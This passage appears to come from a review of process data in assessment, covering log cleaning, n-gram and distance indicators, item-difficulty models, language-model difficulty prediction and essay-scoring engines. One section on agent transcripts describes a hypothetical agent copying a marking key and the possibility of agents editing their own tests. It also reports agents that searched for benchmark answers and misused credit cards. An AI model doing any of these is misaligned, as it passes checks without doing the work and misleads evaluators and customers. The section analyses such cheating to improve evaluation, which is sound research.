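| 35,606 | Drop into "Can Come" folder | Kept |
| 35,606 | Message 101 moved to "Can Come" folder | Removed |
| 36,636 | View "Can Come" folder | Kept |

The person moved one email, and the software produced four records. Hwangbo and colleagues keep the drag and the drop and remove the two redundant records. Researchers can remove such records by merging all those made within a short interval, which is easy but arbitrary, or by learning which records always occur together in a particular kind of task.

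Analysts also have to correct the timestamps. If the test restarts halfway through, the time goes back to zero, so sorting the records by time would put later events before earlier ones. They have to check duplicates too, because two identical records at the same millisecond are usually an error, but two identical keystrokes may be real typing.

These decisions, and choices about whom to include, can change the data a good deal. The module by Zhang and colleagues starts with 31,677 logs of the climate-control task and drops 118 with a missing or misplaced start or end. *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* includes 30,224 students for the same task, and Chen and colleagues include 16,872. Faulty logs alone can't account for this gap, so readers need to know how each team chose its students.

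### Indicators, short sequences and distances

A cleaned log is a list of actions, but most statistical methods need numbers. The most direct way to get them is to calculate indicators that a theory of the task suggests, such as whether a student varied one control at a time, how long she waited before her first action or how many actions she took. Even a simple count needs interpreting. Hwangbo and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people who took a moderate number of actions were most likely to succeed, perhaps because those who took very few had given up and those who took very many were lost.

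Researchers without a theory can let a program search for short sequences, called n-grams. If someone drags a message, drops it, views a folder, drags another message and drops it, the pairs are drag–drop (twice), drop–view and view–drag. The program gives more weight to sequences that a person repeats and that few others use:

weight = [1 + log(times this person did it)] × log(number of people ÷ number who did it at least once)

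If 100 people in 1,000 use a sequence and one of them uses it three times, its weight for that person is (1 + log 3) × log 10, or about 4.8 with natural logarithms. A sequence that everyone uses has a weight of zero. The number of candidate sequences grows quickly with length. The party task produced 130 different single actions, 1,497 pairs and 5,253 triples. Hwangbo and colleagues kept 76, 497 and 917 of these, respectively.

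N-grams miss plans that stretch over a whole session. Another approach is therefore to measure how different two complete sequences are:

distance = (f + g) ÷ (combined length of both sequences)

Here g counts the actions that occur in only one of the sequences. To get f, the program adds up how far apart the shared actions are in the order, then divides by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose four students each make three trials with the air conditioner:

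| Student | Trials | Distance from Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1_0_0, 0_1_0, 0_0_1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0_0_1, 0_1_0, 1_0_0 | 0.22 |
| Carla | 2_0_0, 0_2_0, 0_0_2 | 1 |
| Dev | 1_1_1, 2_2_1, 1_2_2 | 1 |

Anna, Ben and Carla each varied one control at a time. But Carla pushed the sliders further, so the formula puts her as far from Anna as Dev is, even though Dev always moved all the controls at once. A researcher could prevent this by giving 1_0_0 and 2_0_0 the same label, but that requires a theory of which differences matter.

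A technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each person a set of coordinates, chosen so that people with similar sequences are close together. For the party task, Hwangbo and colleagues use 50 coordinates per person. The coordinates preserve a lot of information but have no obvious meaning, so someone has to check the original logs to learn what a high or low value represents.

### Which actions go with right answers?

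Park, Hwangbo and colleagues (2026), in *A Representation-Learning Item Response Model for Identifying Behaviorally Important Actions*, tried to find the individual actions that matter. They used the logs of 1,996 Americans on 14 PIAAC tasks. A neural network first summarised how and when each person performed each action. These summaries then went into a model of the answers:

log-odds of a right answer = person's ability + easiness of the task + effects of the actions the person took

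Able people do many things differently, so an action may be more common among successful people without contributing to their success. Including ability in the model can correct for this only roughly, because the ability estimate comes from at most 14 tasks.

The model selected 126 of the 2,025 combinations of an action and a task, including 16 in the party task. Reading the replies and dropping messages into the "Can Come" and "Cannot Come" folders were associated with correct answers, while dragging messages 201 and 202, which didn't need sorting, was associated with wrong ones. The person whose log appears above filed message 101, then put messages 201 and 202 into the "Can Come" folder and dragged 201 three more times in the next half-minute. They may have been unsure where it belonged, or may just have had trouble with the mouse.

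In another task, people had to count the blues CDs in a spreadsheet and choose the number from a menu. By far the strongest "important action" was choosing the right number, which is the same as answering correctly. Park and colleagues recognise this and class the task as one where the final choice dominates. They treat the party task as richer in evidence about process, but it has a milder form of the same problem. People answer it by dropping messages into folders, so we would expect those who answered correctly to have done that. Sorting the spreadsheet by genre before counting is better evidence of a method, because a person can do that and still get the answer wrong.

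### Did they have a plan?

A student who has never thought about controlled experiments may move the top slider, click "Apply", reset and try the next slider down, because that is an obvious way to explore an unfamiliar machine. The log will be identical to that of a student who planned the experiment. Clicking "Apply" with every slider at neutral is just as ambiguous, because the student could be checking whether the room changes by itself or clicking for no reason.

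Ercikan, Guo and Por recommend comparing patterns in logs with other evidence, such as think-alouds and questionnaires. They also point out that people can behave differently and still get the same score, and that a given behaviour may relate to performance differently in different populations.

They are less cautious about using indicators to support the scores themselves. They cite, for example, a study in which adults whose actions were closer to an expert's best route through a task tended to score higher, and they take this as support for the validity of the scores. That is reasonable if the experts chose the route before seeing who succeeded, because the prediction could have failed. It doesn't work for indicators that a program selected because they predicted the score. If a program searches 5,000 short sequences of actions and keeps the 50 most closely related to right answers, people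 with right answers will use more of those 50 whatever the task measures. The relationship therefore can't be independent evidence that the score measures problem solving.

Testing the indicators on new people guards against chance findings but doesn't establish what the indicators mean. Zhang and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,304 adults who took all 14 PIAAC tasks. Scores and log data from two or three tasks predicted people's results on seven other tasks about as well as scores alone from seven tasks did. This could make tests much shorter. But the predicted tasks also used simulated software, so the log data may have helped partly by capturing familiarity with menus and dragging, which earlier research linked to differences between age groups.

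Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues proposed a more demanding approach in *From byproduct to design factor* (2021). A researcher uses knowledge of the task to turn log events into small, interpretable pieces of behaviour, such as opening a page that contains relevant information. The researcher then combines these into an indicator, such as total time on relevant pages, and states what it is meant to reflect, in this case how people allocate their mental effort. That interpretation needs its own validation, just as the interpretation of a test score does. Goldhammer and colleagues checked whether an indicator correlates with other measures as the interpretation predicts, and ran experiments to see whether it changes as expected.

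As a correlational check on the climate-control task, researchers could show students two planned experiments and ask which would reveal what the central control does. If the strategy indicator reflects understanding, students who varied one control at a time should choose correctly more often than equally able students who didn't. In an experiment, researchers could charge a randomly chosen half of the students for each trial. Students with a plan should still run the three trials they need, while students without one should often stop before they have tried every control.

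Validation of this kind has not been a major theme of the field. *The use of process data in large-scale assessments* (Anghel, Khorramdel and von Davier, 2024) used a computer program to group 221 empirical studies by topic and found six recurring topics: models of response times, other work on response times, aberrant test-taking, action sequences, complex problem solving and digital writing. Validation was not a separate topic, though some of the studies do validate their indicators.

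### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands or opening web pages. The software that runs it can save every command and its result, along with any text the model wrote in between. That record is fuller than the climate-control log, which leaves out whatever a student does between clicks on "Apply".

A transcript can show that an agent passed a task without doing what the task was meant to test. Suppose researchers turn the climate-control task into a program and give it to two agents. One applies 1_0_0, 0_1_0 and 0_0_1 and submits the right diagram. The other lists the files on the computer, opens the one that contains the marking key and copies the diagram from it. Both agents pass, but the researchers can reject the second pass as evidence of problem solving without inferring a plan, because the transcript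 shows that the agent opened the key. If a transcript shows no shortcut, the agent may still have remembered the answer from its training text.

Shortcuts can also make comparisons of models' pass rates misleading. Suppose two models each pass 80 tasks out of 100, but the transcripts show that one of them copied the marking key in 40 of its passes. Only that model's other 40 passes are evidence of problem solving.

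Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues made log reading part of the evaluation in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and used language models to help inspect the transcripts. They found that some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards when booking flights, which matters to a customer even if the booking is right. Nobody could read that many transcripts closely, but language models can make mistakes, so researchers need to check a sample by hand, as they do when a program codes think-alouds.

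Some actions remain ambiguous even in a complete transcript. An agent that edits the tests for its own code may be cheating, or it may have found a faulty test. With agents, researchers can often settle whether the action mattered by rerunning the task from the moment before it under different conditions. For example, they could remove the marking key from the climate-control program and restart the agent 100 times from the same point. If the agent passed 90 times out of 100 with the key but only 40 without it, at least half of its passes with the key probably depended on it.

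## Can a model of the solution steps predict how hard an item is?

A model of the solution steps can often predict an item's difficulty well, especially when researchers have built the items from a small set of known features. If a step makes equations harder, fewer people should correctly solve the equations that require it. Researchers score each item on the features that should call for each step, then check whether the scores predict how many people get the item right. A good prediction supports the model, but people may still be solving the items in another way.

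### The Rasch model and the linear logistic test model

The percentage of people who get an item right depends on who took it. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, separates a person's ability from an item's difficulty:

P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as the person's ability θ. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

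The Rasch model gives every item its own difficulty but doesn't explain it. In 1973 the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model (LLTM), which builds each difficulty from the item's features:

b_i = Σ q_ik η_k + c

The number q_ik is how much of feature k item i contains, and η_k is the difficulty that each unit of the feature adds. The constant c sets the zero point. Researchers fill in the q values themselves, and a program estimates the weights from people's answers. Suppose it finds these weights for a set of equations, with c = −1.5:

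| Feature | Weight | 3x + 7 = 22 | 5x + 7 = 2x + 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to isolate x | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| x on both sides | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer is a fraction | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The first equation has a difficulty of (2 × 0.6) − 1.5 = −0.3, and the second has a difficulty of (3 × 0.6) + 0.9 + 0.7 − 1.5 = 1.9. A student with an ability of 0 has a 57% chance of solving the first and a 13% chance of solving the second. For 40 such equations, the Rasch model would require estimating 40 difficulties, while the LLTM requires estimating three weights and a constant. The LLTM can also predict the difficulty of an equation that nobody has tried.

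### Embretson's cognitive design system

Susan Embretson, whose work on construct representation helped start this line of research, turned the idea into a way of writing tests. She published her cognitive design system in 1998. A later chapter by Embretson, in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, describes four stages:

1. **Model existing items.** Researchers work out the likely steps from earlier studies, score the items on features that should affect those steps, and test whether the features predict both difficulty and response time.
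2. **Write new items from the model.** They combine the features systematically, so that features that usually occur together in the old items vary separately. Then they test the model again.
3. **Write a program that generates items.** It works from blueprints called item structures, which fix the features but leave the particular shapes or words open.
4. **Try the generated items in a live test.** When she wrote the chapter, Embretson had not yet done this for her main example.

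That example was a pattern item like those in Raven's matrices. Carpenter, Just and Shell proposed in 1990 that people solve these items by finding which figures correspond across the cells and keeping track of the rules they have found. They supported this account with a computer simulation, eye tracking and experiments. On their theory, an item should be harder if it has more rules or more abstract ones. Embretson added three features that should make the figures harder to take in: overlaid, fused and distorted shapes.

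These five features explained 79% of the variance in difficulty among items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Embretson then wrote 150 new items, five for each of 30 structures, and the features predicted their difficulty nearly as well. A later analysis of 90 of them gave these weights:

difficulty = −2.14 + 0.72 × rules + 0.78 × abstraction − 0.75 × fusion − 0.37 × distortion

The weights for rules and abstraction fit the theory. The negative weights are odd because they mean fused and distorted shapes made items easier. Perhaps fusing two shapes gives people fewer separate objects to track, but the equation can't show that.

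The features also failed to explain much of the variation among items. Embretson compared them with a model that gave each of the 30 structures its own difficulty and its own discrimination (how sharply an item separates people of higher and lower ability). Her log-likelihoods imply that, relative to a model that treats all items as alike, the features improved fit only about 55% as much as this fuller model did.

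Even an imperfect prediction can be useful. Embretson reports that developers typically lose 30% to 50% of hand-written items when they try them out. If they could predict difficulty well enough, they could skip some tryouts. The scores would be slightly less precise, but adding a few items to the test would make up for that.

### Reading, number series and school mathematics

Reading items are harder to model because it is difficult to say what a passage demands. In 2006 Joanna Gorin and Embretson studied paragraph comprehension items from the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Features that affect how hard it is to decide between the options contributed significantly to the prediction of item difficulty, but features that affect how hard the passage is to understand did not. This should worry a developer who wants the test to measure how well people understand difficult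 prose.

In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) modelled the difficulty of number series items using five features, such as whether an item interleaves two series. For example, 1 2 2 4 3 6 4 8 alternates between 1 2 3 4 and 2 4 6 8. The features explained 69% of the variance in difficulty among 49 items, which 570 adults took in two overlapping sets. One item was still much harder than others generated from the same template.

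In a much larger study, *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) used 48 templates to generate 612 mathematics items that relied mostly on pictures. The data came from 35,058 pupils in Grades 1, 3 and 5 who took Luxembourg's national school tests. For each template, experts decided which features should affect difficulty and which should not. In one, first-graders had to put objects in order. The experts expected descending order to be harder because children have to suppress the habit of linking larger objects with larger numbers.

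The study reports that its models explained 82% of the variance in difficulty for numbers and operations and 65% for space and shape. Each figure is actually the share of a template's items that could be grouped with others by their features, rather than each needing its own difficulty, averaged across templates. If every item counts equally, the shares are 80% and 54%. The researchers accepted a grouping if it didn't make the fit significantly worse, which is a fairly easy standard to meet when few pupils see each item.

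The pictures affected difficulty more than the experts had expected. Changing the setting of a numbers problem affected its difficulty in six of seven templates in Grade 1 and seven of eight in Grade 3, but only two of eight in Grade 5. A model that included only the mathematical steps would not have predicted these effects.

### Why a good prediction doesn't prove the steps

An item's features can predict its difficulty without describing how anyone solves it. In 1981, Drum and colleagues found that surface features of the passages, questions and options explained about three-quarters of the variation in difficulty on reading tests, according to *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). A feature such as sentence length may predict difficulty because long sentences are hard to read, or because they tend to appear in passages that also require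 more inference.

Developers can predict an item's difficulty without any theory of how students solve it. If they change 3x + 7 = 22 to 4x + 5 = 25, the new equation will probably be about as hard, whatever method students use. Embretson describes a study of GRE mathematics items in which copies of this kind behaved very similarly.

Extra operations in an equation make both Anna's and Ben's methods harder, as do larger numbers. The number of operations could therefore predict difficulty well even in a class where everyone uses Ben's method.

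Different theories can also fit about equally well. When Embretson replaced the number and abstractness of the rules with a single measure of memory load, the variance explained for Raven's items rose only from 79% to 81%. The difficulties predicted by Loe and colleagues' five features correlated 0.98 with those predicted by an older scheme, although the new features fitted the answers significantly better. The correlation is high partly because the older scheme is a simplified version of the new one.

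The choice of statistical model can matter as much as the choice of features. In Carpenter, Just and Shell's theory, people need to find every rule in a matrix to solve it. If 80% of people can find one rule and 50% can find another, and the two are independent, only 40% should solve an item that needs both. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025) compared a model that multiplies probabilities like this with the LLTM, which adds difficulties. The data came from 633 people, recruited mainly through schools and clubs for the gifted. The LLTM's item difficulties correlated 0.91 with the observed ones, and the multiplying model's correlated 0.70.

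The study concludes that the multiplicative theory doesn't hold in its original form. That conclusion goes a little too far, because adding difficulties in the LLTM multiplies the odds of success. Each extra rule still reduces the chance of solving the whole item, so the LLTM's better fit doesn't show that people can solve an item without finding every rule.

Which features were hard also depended on the model. Overlapping and fused shapes added the most difficulty in the LLTM but were among the easiest features in one version of the multiplying model. Embretson's negative weight for fusion is also in the opposite direction to the LLTM result, although her items and test-takers were different.

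Another problem is that the LLTM used nine features to explain the difficulties of only 18 items. Nine meaningless features would explain about 53% of the variance by chance (9 ÷ 17). The usual correction reduces the reported 83% to about 63%. The predictions also had a correlation of 0.89 with item difficulty in a separate group of people, but that group took the same items, and new items would have been a better test.

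### An average that describes nobody

The LLTM gives each feature one weight for everyone. Suppose x on both sides confuses half the students in a school but fractional answers don't, and the other half have the opposite problem. Students solve 30% of the equations that have the feature that confuses them and 90% of those that don't. Across the school, students will solve 60% of the equations with x on both sides and 60% of those with fractional answers. The model's weights will therefore show both features as moderately hard, even though each student finds one hard and the other easy.

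Krishnan and Savelka (2026), in *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, similarly argue that current methods for predicting difficulty usually assume a single-peaked distribution of ability and overlook differences in students' misconceptions. They instead use records of students' answers to identify groups who behave differently.

Weights can also change with age. In the Luxembourg study, carrying a digit in addition made items significantly harder in Grade 3 but not in Grade 5, perhaps because older pupils had practised it so much. A developer who took the weight from third-graders would overestimate how hard such items are for fifth-graders.

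### Why changing a feature is better evidence

In an existing test, features tend to occur together. If every equation with x on both sides also needs three steps, nobody can tell from the answers which feature makes it hard. Researchers can separate them by writing equations with every combination:

| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| **x on one side** | 3x + 7 = 22 | (3x + 7) ÷ 2 = 11 |
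| **x on both sides** | 3x = x + 10 | 4x + 7 = x + 22 |

All four equations have the answer 5. If those with x on both sides are harder in both columns, the number of steps can't explain the difference. The advantage of the second stage of Embretson's system is that it allows this kind of comparison. In the original matrix items, those with overlaid shapes tended to have more rules, so she had to write new items to vary the two separately. In a later experiment, Kristen Diehl and Embretson combined eight structures with different ways of displaying the shapes. The display affected difficulty and response time, but much less than the rules did.

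An experiment of this kind shows that changing the feature changes the difficulty, but it doesn't necessarily show which mental step is responsible. Adding a rule to a matrix gives people more to remember and may also give them more to look at. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding shapes that follow no new rule, or by letting people write down each rule as they find it. If memory is the problem, notes should help most on items with many rules.

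### Asking language models how hard an item is

Developers would save much work if a language model could estimate how hard students would find a new item. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested 21 models on medical, reading and mathematics items whose difficulty was based on real test-takers' results. They compared each model's ranking of the items from easy to hard with the students' ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.28. It ranged from 0.13 for medical items to 0.41 for mathematics, and GPT-5 did worse overall (0.34) than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44).

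Li and colleagues also treated the models as students, fitting a Rasch model to the models' right and wrong answers. The difficulties this produced correlated only 0.13 to 0.39 with those for people. Li and colleagues describe this as an even worse match than the models' direct estimates of difficulty, but it is about the same as the match for the average model's direct estimates. One reason for the weak match is that the models correctly answer many items that are hard for people. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the hardest third of the medical items.

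Telling a model to answer like a weak student hardly helped, typically changing its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But averaging a model's difficulty estimates across several such roles helped, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out random variation, not to successfully imitating students.

More recent models have not solved the problem. Wang and colleagues asked models to classify 1,443 reading and writing items as easy, medium or hard. All of them had trouble with the hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. GPT-4.1 again gave the best result from direct questioning, with a weighted kappa of 0.58, but ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on items of known difficulty, reached 0.63. Being good at a test doesn't seem to help a model much in identifying where students go wrong.

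### Using reasoning traces to predict human difficulty

A reasoning trace may contain information about difficulty that a direct estimate leaves out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed Epi2Diff in *Cognitive Episodes in LLM Reasoning Traces Enable Interpretable Human Item Difficulty Prediction*. Two models solve each item, and a program divides their traces into episodes such as reading, planning, carrying out a calculation and verifying. The program then measures the length of each trace, the share taken up by each kind of episode, and how often one kind follows another. A classifier combines these measurements with a numerical summary of the item's text to predict how hard the item is for people.

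Each of 1,075 SAT mathematics questions was labelled easy, medium or hard. Predictions of these labels were 61% accurate on the test set using the question text alone, and 73% accurate with the trace measurements added. That is a substantial gain, but a language model trained directly on the questions reached 70%. If the test set was a fifth of the questions, as the reported accuracies suggest, the language model got only seven fewer right. On SAT reading and writing questions, Epi2Diff was less than one percentage point ahead of the best alternative. It explained 40% of the variance in difficulty on an English reading test, but only 12% on a medical examination.

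On the mathematics questions, harder items tended to have longer traces, with a larger share of calculation and smaller shares of reading, planning and verifying. This breakdown is more informative than a single difficulty estimate, because a developer could see that a supposedly hard reasoning item mainly produced arithmetic. Students may find the item hard for a different reason, though. Wang, Li and colleagues call the traces proxy evidence, not direct observations of human thinking.

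Other results are mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people were less accurate on everyday reasoning items for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer traces. But *How Hard is Math?* (2026) found that measures taken from language models matched human difficulty ratings poorly on problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates.

### Predicting which items models fail

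Researchers can also use the demands of a task to predict where a language model will fail. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating a task's demands, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it requires. They used a language model to rate items from 63 tasks on these scales, then compared the ratings with the results of 15 models.

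This gives each model a profile of abilities. If a model solves most items up to level 3 on a reasoning scale and few above it, it will probably fail a new item at level 5, even if the item comes from an unfamiliar benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings predicted success on individual items better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

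The approach avoids one weakness of the LLTM by making a separate prediction for each model instead of averaging over solvers who may work differently. But the ratings could still predict failure for the wrong reason. Items that require more reasoning may also be rarer in training text, so a model that relied on memorized answers would fail them more often too.

Difficulty can also come from the item itself. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes a method for proposing features in ordinary words and testing how well they predict the difficulty of benchmark questions. The features did about as well as predictors that are hard to interpret. One feature, a flawed reference answer, was rare but had a very large effect. Questions with this flaw look hard because correct answers are marked wrong.

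Students' results can also help predict which items models miss. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) studied this using 339 mathematics items from South Korea's national university entrance exam. The share of students who got an item wrong was a better predictor than the item's topic, length, point value or whether it included a figure. The length of the models' output was a better predictor still. The study nevertheless argues against defining difficulty by models' performance, because researchers could then no longer ask whether models fail on the same items as people.

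## Do human and automated essay raters judge what they are meant to judge?

Human and automated raters only partly judge what they are meant to judge, and close agreement on scores can hide this. Human raters attend to ideas, organisation and language, but also to length, and they bring habits from earlier marking. Automated raters can match human scores while relying on different things from those human raters attend to.

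An essay has no answer key, so its score depends on the rater's response process as well as the writer's. Suppose Anna and Ben write about whether school should start later. Anna makes one good argument and answers an objection to it in 250 words. Ben makes the same point three times in 600 words. Under the rubric, or scoring guide, raters should reward the quality of the argument, but a rater who likes long essays gives Anna 3 out of 6 and Ben 5. Researchers could study how both students wrote without learning why Ben scored higher.

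Bejar (2012), in *Rater Cognition*, treats the rater's thinking as part of the evidence for what a score means. That thinking also matters for automated scoring, because developers usually build scoring programs to reproduce human scores. Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, warns that such programs can inherit raters' biases, and adds that researchers know little about what raters think under real scoring conditions.

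### What raters notice

In *Scoring TOEFL Essays and TOEFL 2000 Prototype Writing Tasks*, Cumming, Kantor and Powers (2001) recorded experienced raters thinking aloud about essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. In the first phase, ten raters each scored 60 essays on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers gave them no rubric, to see which criteria the raters would use by themselves.

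The transcripts contained 37 kinds of behaviour. Some, such as working out an unclear phrase, helped raters understand the essay, and others, such as assessing its logic, helped them judge it. Raters typically glanced at the length and layout, judged the ideas and language as they read, and then summed up their impressions in a score.

One rater, called Jane in the study, began by looking for essays that were "obviously extremely short and good candidates for getting a score of 1". If she had written a rationale afterwards, she might have mentioned only a lack of supporting detail. A think-aloud can capture a first impression that a rater would leave out of a written rationale.

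Another rater, Scott, noticed that he always considered content and organisation before language. He traced this to a published scale he had used for several years. Eight of the ten raters thought that earlier scales had influenced them at least slightly, so raters who switch to a new rubric may still partly apply the old one.

In the second phase, seven American raters who specialised in native speakers' writing thought aloud while rating 40 of the same essays, and they behaved much like the first group. But the study can't show which of the things raters mentioned determined their scores. Cumming and colleagues describe the reports as "often just glimpses" of the criteria raters used. They didn't analyse the scores because each rater had applied different criteria.

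Wolfe's *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols* compares two groups of raters, those whose scores often agree with other raters' scores for the same essays and those whose scores agree less often. The two groups considered different aspects of the essays and made their decisions differently. These findings could help testing programmes train raters, but agreement is a limited standard. If most raters reward length, someone who ignores it will agree with them less often and look like a poor rater.

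Raters' comments may also be a poor guide to how they score. *Rater expertise in a second language speaking assessment*, a thesis on raters of spoken English, found no obvious relationship between raters' comments and their scoring patterns. A rater who often mentions grammar, for example, may not give it more weight than other raters do. The thesis did find that more proficient raters took longer to decide and reviewed sample responses more often.

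### Does thinking aloud change the ratings?

Across many tasks, thinking aloud has little effect on accuracy on average, but it seems to change how some people rate essays. In *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, Barkaoui (2007) had four raters score essays silently and while thinking aloud. The raters differed from one another in scores and decision-making by more than the choice of rating scale could explain.

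Barkaoui tested the effect of thinking aloud directly in a larger study, published in 2011. With each of two rating scales, 25 raters scored 12 essays silently and then 12 others while thinking aloud. Their severity when silent correlated 0.83 with their severity when thinking aloud. However, 10 of the 50 statistical tests for a change in an individual rater's severity were significant, while chance alone would produce two or three.

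Nineteen of the raters said thinking aloud hadn't affected their scores. Nine said they couldn't put all their thoughts into words, and six said hearing their own voice made them second-guess themselves. Reading aloud also seemed to draw raters' attention to small errors and make it harder to follow the essay as a whole. If so, a researcher who used think-alouds to find out whether raters give grammar too much weight could partly cause them to do so.

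In the experiment, the silent ratings always came first and the two conditions used different essays, so some of the changes in severity may be due to practice or to the essays themselves.

### How a scoring engine works

ETS, which runs the TOEFL, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. Developers train such a program on a few hundred essays that people have scored. The program measures features of each essay, such as its length and rate of grammatical errors. A statistical procedure then finds the weighting of these features that best predicts the human scores.

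A very simple engine might end up with this formula:

score = 2 + (0.005 × number of words) − (10 × errors per word)

Suppose Anna makes 5 errors in 250 words and Ben makes 12 in 600, so both make 0.02 errors per word. The formula gives Anna 2 + 1.25 − 0.2, or about 3, and Ben 2 + 3 − 0.2, or about 5. Students who write longer essays often write better ones, so the formula's scores could match those of good human raters on most essays and still rank these two students in the wrong order.

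*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali & Burstein, 2006) describes the program's 12 features as approximations to the qualities raters care about. For organisation, the program checks for a thesis, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion, and it gives no extra credit for a fourth main point. It can't judge whether the support is good because it doesn't understand the essay.

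Even so, Attali and Burstein estimate that e-rater's scores would correlate almost perfectly with human scores if both were free of measurement error. They acknowledge that agreement alone does not show that a scoring method is valid, because a program that scored essays only by length could agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Perelman, in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, cites them to argue against automated scoring.

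Essay length seems to matter a great deal in automated scoring. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite one study in which length accounted for about 60% of the variation in e-rater's scores, and another in which it accounted for 85% for a rival program, IntelliMetric. This is partly defensible, since longer essays may contain more ideas, and length also predicts human ratings well. In an experiment by McGee, automated scores stayed the same when he changed the order of sentences and the truth of statements in essays, which is harder to defend.

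### Writing essays to fool the engine

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested whether people could deliberately exploit such weaknesses. They invited writers to produce essays that an early version of e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. According to Zhang, one writer submitted a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. The program gave it the highest possible score, and human raters gave it the lowest.

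The program could therefore give longer essays higher scores without checking whether they said anything new. Ordinary comparisons with human scores could easily miss the problem, because few students write like that when they expect a person to read their work. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a summary of the research, reports that later versions flag such essays. Zhang notes that students may still raise their scores with memorised passages and sophisticated words, though these can impress human raters too.

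### Letting experts choose the weights

If the weights are the problem, writing experts could set them instead. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, tried this with essays by 1,255 eighth-graders. Two committees of five experts divided 100% of the score among five aspects of writing. These were their first averages for one of the two essay topics, beside e-rater's usual weights:

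| Aspect | Committee 1 | Committee 2 | e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 13% | 16% | 43% |
| Organisation and development | 37% | 36% | 14% |
| Vocabulary related to the topic | 28% | 35% | 6% |
| Word complexity | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Essay length | 11% | 4% | 30% |

The committees agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with e-rater. Ben-Simon and Bennett describe e-rater's weights as statistical, but its developers had chosen the 30% weight for length as a default, partly to stop length from counting even more.

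The experts then learned how the program measured each aspect and revised their weights. Only the first committee saw e-rater's weights, and it moved its own closer to them, raising the weight for length to 19%. Scores from its version of the program correlated 0.74 with the average of two human ratings, about the same as e-rater's usual 0.73. The second committee cut the weight for length to 2%, and the correlation for its version was lower, at 0.67.

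The first committee's scores also correlated more strongly with essay length (0.87) than e-rater's usual scores did (0.81), even though the committee had given length less weight. It had put more weight on organisation and development, which the program measures by the number of parts in an essay and their average length. Multiplying those two numbers gives roughly the total number of words, so putting more weight on them indirectly rewarded length.

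Other evidence suggests that the second committee's weights didn't capture its members' own judgement either. The members reviewed 60 essays on this topic for which the program, using their weights, differed from a human rater by at least two points. Their own scores correlated 0.80 with the human rater's and only 0.28 with the program's. The researchers chose these essays because the scores disagreed, so the program would do better on ordinary essays. But when the two scores were far apart, the experts usually sided with the human rater.

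### Can people at least inspect the engine?

A defender of e-rater can reply that its features are easier to inspect than a human rater's reasons. Attali and Burstein make a version of this argument. The first e-rater used a different set of features for each essay topic, drawn from about 60, whereas the second uses the same 12 for every topic and can also give them the same weights across a test. A teacher can find out that a fourth main point does not raise the score, and ETS can change that rule, but nobody can inspect or change a human rater's preference for long essays in the same way.

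The reply is sound but limited. Researchers could trace the committee's unexpected emphasis on length only because they knew what the program counted. But inspecting a feature doesn't make it a measure of good writing. In 2013 Zhang, who also worked at ETS, thought the technology was not ready to be the only rater in high-stakes tests. At that time the TOEFL combined e-rater's score with a person's, and the GRE used the program only to check the human score.

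### Comparing rationales from models and people

Language models can read a rubric, score an essay and write a rationale that discusses the essay's argument. Nobody has to choose the scoring features in advance, so there is no short list of features to inspect. The rationale is not a reliable substitute for that list, because models sometimes give false accounts of how they reached an answer.

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) compared seven models with human raters on 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese (*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*). OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.86 and 0.90 between GPT-4o and the two raters, and 0.87 between the raters themselves. Google's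 Gemini 1.5 agreed with them much less, with kappas of 0.44 and 0.46.

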